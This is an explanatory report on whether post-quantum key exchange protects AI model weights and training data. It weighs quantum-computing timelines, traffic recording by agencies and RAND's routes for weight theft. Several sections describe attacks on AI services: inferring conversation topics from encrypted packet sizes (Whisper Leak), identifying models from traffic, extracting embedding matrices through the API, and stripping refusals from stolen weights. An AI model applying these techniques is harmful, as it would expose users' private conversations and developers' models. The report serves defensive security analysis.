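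Elliptic curves are easier for a quantum computer to break than RSA. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve takes 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, about a hundredth of the gates needed for RSA-2048. A superconducting machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could do this in minutes. The estimate is for the curve that Bitcoin uses, but the curves in TLS are the same size. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the resources needed to attack P-256, one of the TLS curves, as a theorem in the Lean proof checker.

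Recorded TLS traffic mostly depends on elliptic curves rather than RSA, so the elliptic-curve estimate is the relevant one. David Shaw, chief analyst at the research firm Global Quantum Intelligence, cites work by Google, Oratomic and Alice & Bob to argue that dating the threat by RSA-2048 is now misleading, because quantum computers will break 256-bit curves much earlier.

Other designs published in 2026 need far fewer physical qubits. Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, use an error-correcting code that packs many logical qubits into one block, and estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take under 100,000 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses a similar code on atoms held in place by lasers, and gives an estimate of 10,000 to 26,000 physical qubits for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve.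 Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, use a superconducting circuit that inherently suppresses one of the two main kinds of error.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Atomic qubits, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days |
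| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | about 30,000 | 1 hour |

The smallest qubit estimates depend on the most optimistic assumptions. Pappalardo and colleagues work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits, and their main result assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years without a particular kind of error, which they say is far beyond anything measured so far. If that time is about an hour, the machine needed to break RSA-2048 roughly doubles in size, to 45,000 qubits. The more conventional estimates have gaps too. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney assumes a grid with no defective qubits.

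The running times hardly matter to an attacker who has recorded one transfer of a model. After waiting ten years for a quantum computer, the attacker can wait another 97 days for it to find the key. The running times do matter for user requests, because each session needs its own calculation. A machine that takes an hour per key could break at most 8,760 sessions in a year.

Public estimates may also become a worse guide to the threat. Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a reader that the circuits exist and have the stated size without revealing them. They think researchers should now stop publishing the details of better attacks. But Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, report that an open design needing comparable resources for the main step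 appeared about three months later. In a public contest to shrink that step, competitors cut the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates by 86 per cent, according to *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026).

### How far away the hardware is

No known quantum computer can break a key exchange. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists processors with about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and experiments with up to 96 logical qubits. Atom-based machines have held more than 6,000 qubits in place and computed with error correction on up to 500. The smallest published design for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography needs only 20 times as many qubits as that 500-qubit computation.

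Counting qubits is misleading, however, because a machine also has to run billions of steps without an uncorrected error. Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, ran random circuits of increasing size on processors from Google, IBM and Quantinuum and recorded the largest each could complete. Google's Willow managed 216 operations, an IBM machine 204 and Quantinuum's Helios 1,504. Factoring RSA-2048 takes about 250 million in the same unit, so Helios is about five orders of magnitude short. Breaking an elliptic-curve key needs about a tenth as many gates per run, which would put it at roughly 25 million.

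Quantinuum's score has doubled about every 1.4 years and IBM's about every 2.1. If those trends continued, machines would reach the RSA-2048 level between 2050 and 2070, and Quantinuum's would reach the elliptic-curve level less than five years earlier. Some hardware companies aim in their roadmaps for comparable capability in the early 2030s. Proctor and colleagues calculate that progress would have to be four times as fast to achieve this.

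Error correction could produce that speed-up. The scores above come from machines that use their physical qubits directly, and Proctor and colleagues expect that approach to stall at around 10,000 operations. Logical qubits, which are error-corrected, don't have that limit, but they currently do worse. A simple error-corrected version of Helios completed only 40 operations.

Logical qubits are improving quickly. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, stored one logical qubit in 73 of Helios's physical qubits. The logical qubit failed about five times per million cycles of error correction, and each step up in code size cut the failure rate by a factor of about 12.

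The one-hour attack on an elliptic curve by Pappalardo and colleagues uses 1,462 logical qubits for 3.6 billion cycles, which gives about 5 trillion chances to fail. At five failures per million chances, there would be about 26 million failures. If the failure rate kept falling by a factor of 12 with each of seven more increases in code size, less than one failure would remain on average. Each logical qubit would then take 661 physical qubits, and the whole machine would need nearly a million, while Helios has 98. This estimate is rough because the trend rests on only three code sizes, with 3 failures in 29,000 trials at the largest. Finishing in an hour would also require a million cycles a second, and ion traps run much more slowly.

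Experts expect faster progress than the benchmark trends alone would suggest. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts how likely a code-breaking quantum computer was. The average estimates were 28 to 49 per cent within 10 years and 51 to 70 per cent within 15. According to a summary on quantum.security, the report came out on 9 March 2026 and its 10-year figure is the highest in the series. Most of the year's lower estimates appeared after that. An operator could reasonably plan for such a machine around 2040 and treat the early 2030s as possible.

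### Is anyone recording the traffic?

Mosca's inequality assumes that an adversary has a copy of the traffic. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already copying traffic, but it gave no examples, and it has a reason to stress the danger because it wants organisations to hurry. Better evidence comes from what intelligence agencies are known to have done.

In 2013 newspapers published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The documents described Tempora, a British programme that tapped undersea fibre-optic cables and kept the contents for about three days, which suggests that storing everything was impractical at the time. Another programme, MUSCULAR, copied traffic from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Those links were not encrypted, and Google sped up its work on encrypting them. AI developers now send weights over links of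 the same kind. The documents also included NSA rules letting analysts keep encrypted messages for as long as they might be useful for codebreaking, although most other material had a time limit.

Nobody has publicly documented a case of an adversary recording an AI developer's weights in transit. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a victim can't see a tap that only copies light from a cable, and a recording that nobody can read yet causes no visible harm. A better reason to doubt it is that a government that wants a competitor's model wants it this year, and would get it sooner by breaking into the developer's computers than by waiting for a quantum computer. Recording makes more sense for an agency that already taps cables and can store the traffic at little extra cost.

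Storing recorded traffic is cheap if the recorder can tell which traffic to keep. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At one byte per parameter, a copy takes 2.8 terabytes, which would cost about $34 a year to store at the cloud price that Blanco-Romero and colleagues used. If a developer sent an update of that size every ten minutes, a year of updates would take up 147,000 terabytes and cost about $1.8 million a year to store. But nearly all of that data would be redundant, and keeping one update a week would take only 146 terabytes, or about $1,800 a year.

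TLS encrypts the contents of a transfer but doesn't hide its size or the addresses at each end, so an eavesdropper can easily pick out several terabytes moving between the same two addresses at regular intervals. MACsec also encrypts the addresses, so an eavesdropper on a MACsec line has to keep all the traffic. A 400-gigabit line running at full capacity carries about 4,300 terabytes a day, and storing one year of that traffic would cost about $19 million a year. A large intelligence agency could afford this for a few chosen lines, but not for every line between data centres.

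### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stolen weights are worth less once anybody can download an equally good model. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the best open-weight model was then about three months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index of model capability.

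Other measurements give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked each open model that set a new record and found gaps of 2.2 to 9.8 months. The gap was wider in the early years. According to SemiAnalysis, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, but took only seven months to match GPT-4o.

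All these gaps are much shorter than the wait for a quantum computer. On the most optimistic hardware roadmap, somebody who records the best closed model of December 2026 could decrypt it in 2032. If open models lag closed ones by a year, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model since the end of 2027.

The lag may understate how long weights stay valuable. The comparisons use released models, but a developer copies weights between data centres throughout training, months before any release, and may never release some of them. That could add a year or so. The lag also depends on open developers continuing to publish their best work. Kimi K3, for example, came third on one index in July, behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). If such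 companies decided to sell their models instead, or a government told them to stop publishing, the weights recorded that year would stay scarce for longer.

A model's dangerous capabilities can still matter after better models exist. Its hacking skill becomes less useful as defenders fix the software flaws it finds, but they can't fix human biology the same way, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen would still be dangerous in 2040. Hosted models refuse such requests and log them, but a thief with the weights can remove the refusals. Decrypting stolen weights would add to the danger only if no open model had the same ability by then, and so far open models have been gaining such abilities within months. A report of 29 October listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into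 working attacks for about $1,000 each. Long secrecy therefore matters mostly for the weights of models so dangerous that every developer, open or closed, holds them back.

Training methods could also stay valuable longer than the model they produced, since developers can reuse a good method on the next one. A full checkpoint reveals the model's architecture and the state of the optimiser, and the code and data sent with it reveal much of the rest of the method. But competitors tend to find the same methods themselves. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, attributes Kimi K3 to good execution in known areas such as data, algorithms and architecture, and little of it to copying the outputs of American models. A method might stay valuable for a few years, but probably not for fifteen.

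### Data that does not expire

Training data loses value differently from weights. Much of a language model's corpus comes from public web pages and needs no secrecy, although a developer might want to hide which pages it chose. The sensitive part is data that was never public, such as users' conversations, medical records, and company documents that the developer licensed on condition of confidentiality.

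Medical records in training data stay sensitive even after newer models replace the one trained on them. In the United States, the privacy rule that binds hospitals and insurers protects a patient's identifiable records until 50 years after death. For a patient who is 20 today, that protection could last more than a century. Company documents have no fixed term of secrecy, and a licence may require them to be kept secret for as long as they stay unpublished.

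An attacker needs a separate quantum calculation to decrypt each user's conversation with a hosted model, and will probably use early quantum computers on more valuable targets. But when the developer later copies a million stored conversations to a training cluster in one connection, a single calculation decrypts them all. This internal copy therefore needs lattice protection at least as much as the connection to the user does. Weights also carry a little of this risk, because models memorise some of their training text, and someone who decrypts an old model could try to extract personal details from it.

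### The inequality with numbers

For weights, the shelf-life x can be estimated from the measured lag of open models behind closed ones, which is 2.2 to 9.8 months (0.2 to 0.8 years). For medical records in training data, x is at least 50 years. The migration time y is about half a year if a developer meets the schedule Anthropic and OpenAI have announced, and about four years if it finishes by the federal deadline at the end of 2030.

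| | Shelf-life x | Migration y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that open models will match | 0.2–0.8 years | 0.5–4 years | 0.7–4.8 years |
| Identifiable medical records | 50–130 years | 0.5–4 years | 50.5–134 years |

The highest sum in the first row is below 5 years. The experts gave a 28 to 49 per cent chance of a code-breaking machine within 10 years, and the chance within 5 must be lower. Most weights therefore pass the test, and they come close to failing only if a developer migrates slowly and the most ambitious hardware roadmaps are right. A withheld model with a lasting dangerous capability would need to stay secret for ten years or more, so its chance of failing would be about the same 28 to 49 per cent.

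The medical records fail under all of the forecasts, even if migration takes no time. Faster migration still helps because it reduces the number of additional records sent using the old key exchange.

If data must stay secret for 50 years or more, it also matters whether ML-KEM itself will remain secure. The expert survey covers quantum computers and doesn't forecast how attacks on lattice problems will improve. A developer can hedge by adding FrodoKEM or a code-based scheme to the key exchange for bulk copies. The developer can also remove names and other identifying details before patient records leave the site that collected them. This protects the patients even if every key exchange eventually fails, as long as nobody can work out their identities from what remains.

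## How weights leak when the connection is secure

Even an unbroken key exchange protects weights only in transit. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, catalogues ways to steal them. The RAND team interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the conclusion), including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. For each suggested route, the team looked for evidence that it had worked against a real system. It kept a route without public evidence only if most experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several vouched for non-public cases.

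The team listed 38 routes in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and forgotten backup copies to bribery and a military takeover of the data centre. A perfect key exchange would narrow three of these routes, close none, and leave the other 35 unaffected. The nearest match is eavesdropping, which includes capturing weights in transit but also covers hidden microphones and cameras. The second is broken encryption, which includes Logjam, a 2015 weakness in older Diffie–Hellman connections, but also forged certificates and login tokens. The third is deliberate backdoors, which include Diffie–Hellman primes that someone could choose in order to decrypt the traffic, but also rigged cipher machines.

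This count doesn't measure risk, because an agency that already taps a cable may find listening easier than bribing an engineer. But a developer can't make up for a weakness on one route by spending more on another. RAND therefore set five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker across all the routes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds for weights |
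|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access control, best-effort encryption in storage |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encryption in transit, logs of sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output, four layers |
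| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated storage network, eight layers |

Encryption in transit is a basic measure, introduced at SL2. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. Its experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

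### Standards since 2024

The RAND study covers only weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends its method to the techniques behind a model and identifies 44 routes by which they could leak. Someone can pass on an insight in a short conversation or a few lines of code, so encryption helps even less than it does for weights. The paper's main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

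The most detailed successor for weights is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They belong to a non-profit task force that works with security engineers from frontier developers and wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft puts every machine that can read the weights inside a "weight enclave" in a single building. No network link may connect two enclaves directly, and large transfers must go on encrypted physical media.

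Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder controls every computer inside. The draft doesn't set a figure, but at one megabit per second a 2.8-terabyte model would take about 260 days to get out.

Less sensitive traffic may travel between buildings through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even this can protect a long-distance link against a state. If it can't, training one model across several sites may be impractical. Their controls for encrypting these links require validated devices but don't name a post-quantum algorithm, so two devices that both rely on elliptic curves could meet them. Using two suppliers protects against a fault in one company's product, but a single mathematical advance could still break both devices.

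Developers' own standards have mostly aimed lower. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied to a model in May 2025, was meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, matched its thresholds for dangerous capabilities to RAND's levels. Each company judges whether it meets its own standard. Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that reaching the top level needs a national effort.

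### How weights have leaked so far

The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The leak came from a person with approved access. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. RAND counts these as one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking irreversibly.

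NovelAI, a company that sells story and image generators, lost its image model in October 2022 when attackers broke into its code repositories. The files soon circulated on file-sharing networks.

Other attackers have used the same interface as paying customers. In 2023 OpenAI argued that offering its best models only through an interface kept the weights "controlled", according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND notes that researchers later used ordinary access to extract the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models. These tables, which link words to the numbers inside the model, are a small part of the weights.

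A competitor without the weights can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move one model's reasoning traces to another model, which could make distillation cheaper.

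None of these cases involved decrypting traffic. But the LLaMA, Mistral and NovelAI leaks became known because somebody published the files, and an intelligence agency would keep its copy secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The known cases show that the simple routes work, but they are weak evidence of how often states use other routes.

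### Decrypted weights and lawful access

TLS stops protecting the weights once the receiving program decrypts the file. The weights are then in the machine's memory, and the processors have to read them unencrypted to compute with them. Anyone who can run code on the machine with enough privileges can copy them, whichever key exchange protected the transfer.

The software around AI models gives attackers many openings. Attackers compromised models and reached sensitive data through flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, according to RAND. A graphics-processor flaw called LeftoverLocals let one program read data that another had left in the processor's memory, possibly including weights. Every research copy or leftover training checkpoint adds a machine to defend.

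An attacker can steal weights without exploiting a software flaw. TLS shows the client that it has reached the right server, and the server then decides whom to admit. If an attacker logs in with an engineer's stolen credentials, the server opens a new connection, runs ML-KEM correctly and sends the attacker the weights. The encryption protects this transfer only from other eavesdroppers.

Attackers can steal credentials cheaply. RAND cites a phishing service that gets past multi-factor authentication for $400 a month. Its experts generally agreed that insiders are also a serious risk. Some said weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

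### What the size and timing of traffic reveal

An eavesdropper can see the size of an encrypted transfer, which helps them choose which copies of weights to record. In user conversations, size and timing can also reveal something about the contents, because hosted models usually send an answer a few words at a time, and the length of each encrypted piece depends on its words.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, measured this on 28 commercial models. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and asked every model each version 100 times. They mixed these with as many as 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to identify the conversations about money laundering using only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted records in the models' answers.

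If one conversation in 10,000 on a line concerns the topic, the best classifier for 17 of the 28 models is projected to find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations with no false alarms. An eavesdropper could do this now, without a quantum computer.

The projection is fragile, however. In McDonald and Bar Or's table of projections by model, every precision figure is either 100 per cent or at most 10.5 per cent, as one would expect from a test with about 2,300 unrelated conversations. One false alarm in 2,300 scales to more than four in 10,000, which would outnumber the one real target. A perfect score therefore means only that no false alarm occurred in a fairly small sample, and McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

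McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences: adding random padding, sending several tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and inserting dummy packets. On models chosen because they resisted these defences, the classifiers' score fell by only 3.5 to 4.8 points from about 98 out of 100. On most other models, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, and they think the remaining leak is probably too small to exploit in practice with current techniques.

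Later work suggests that the problem is wider than one topic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified with 97.7 per cent accuracy which of ten models had produced an answer, using only packet sizes, directions and timing. They trained their classifier on examples from all ten models and ran the models on their own server, so accuracy on the open internet would probably be lower.

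### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing deals with the first gap, the decrypted weights in memory. The processor sets aside a protected area that the operating system and the cloud provider can't read, and encrypts what it writes to outside memory. Remote attestation lets the sender check that such a processor is at the other end before releasing the weights:

1. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
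2. It signs the hash with a private key whose secrecy depends on the chip, and attaches certificates that lead back to the manufacturer.
3. The sender checks the certificates and the signature, and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
4. If everything matches, the sender releases the weights, or the key that decrypts them.

The signed report should also include a hash of the chip's key share for the connection. Otherwise the sender could check one chip and send the weights to a different machine.

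RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this technology was the right next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. It doesn't stop an insider who can get approval for a program that copies the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues add that an attacker might also copy them out by combining several individually authorised operations.

Trust in a lattice key exchange rests on Regev's theorem and its successors, which relate the difficulty of finding a secret to the difficulty of a lattice problem. Trust in attestation depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing keys safe and on the chip not giving up its own key to someone with laboratory equipment, and no theorem guarantees either. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted attestation keys from Intel's protected environment by tapping a server's memory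 with equipment costing under $1,000. Anyone with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one.

The makers of these chips generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell processors also depend on the protected environment of the main processor beside them, so a weakness in one company's chip can expose weights on another's. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that a developer that rents capacity in many places is only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre it uses.

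Intel's server chips sign their reports with P-256, one of the elliptic curves that specialists began to doubt after the NSA's advisory of 2 December 2026. A lattice-based signature would make reports harder to forge by calculation, but it wouldn't help if someone had copied the signing key.

### Why the link still needs protection

A better key exchange leaves 35 of RAND's 38 routes unaffected, but one reason to adopt it anyway is that it is a small change. The usual hybrid exchange adds almost nothing to a large transfer and needs only current software and the right settings. By contrast, RAND expects some of the measures for its higher levels to take years, and the SL5 draft calls for features that chip makers' products don't yet have.

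A developer can repair a weak server before an attacker gets in, but cannot strengthen the encryption on traffic that somebody has already recorded. The encryption therefore has to be stronger at the time of the transfer than present attacks require.

If the link is well protected, a determined state could target the developer's employees or servers instead. Those routes are riskier for the attacker than tapping a cable. A break-in can leave traces in logs and a bribed employee can confess, while a tap may leave no trace on the developer's systems.
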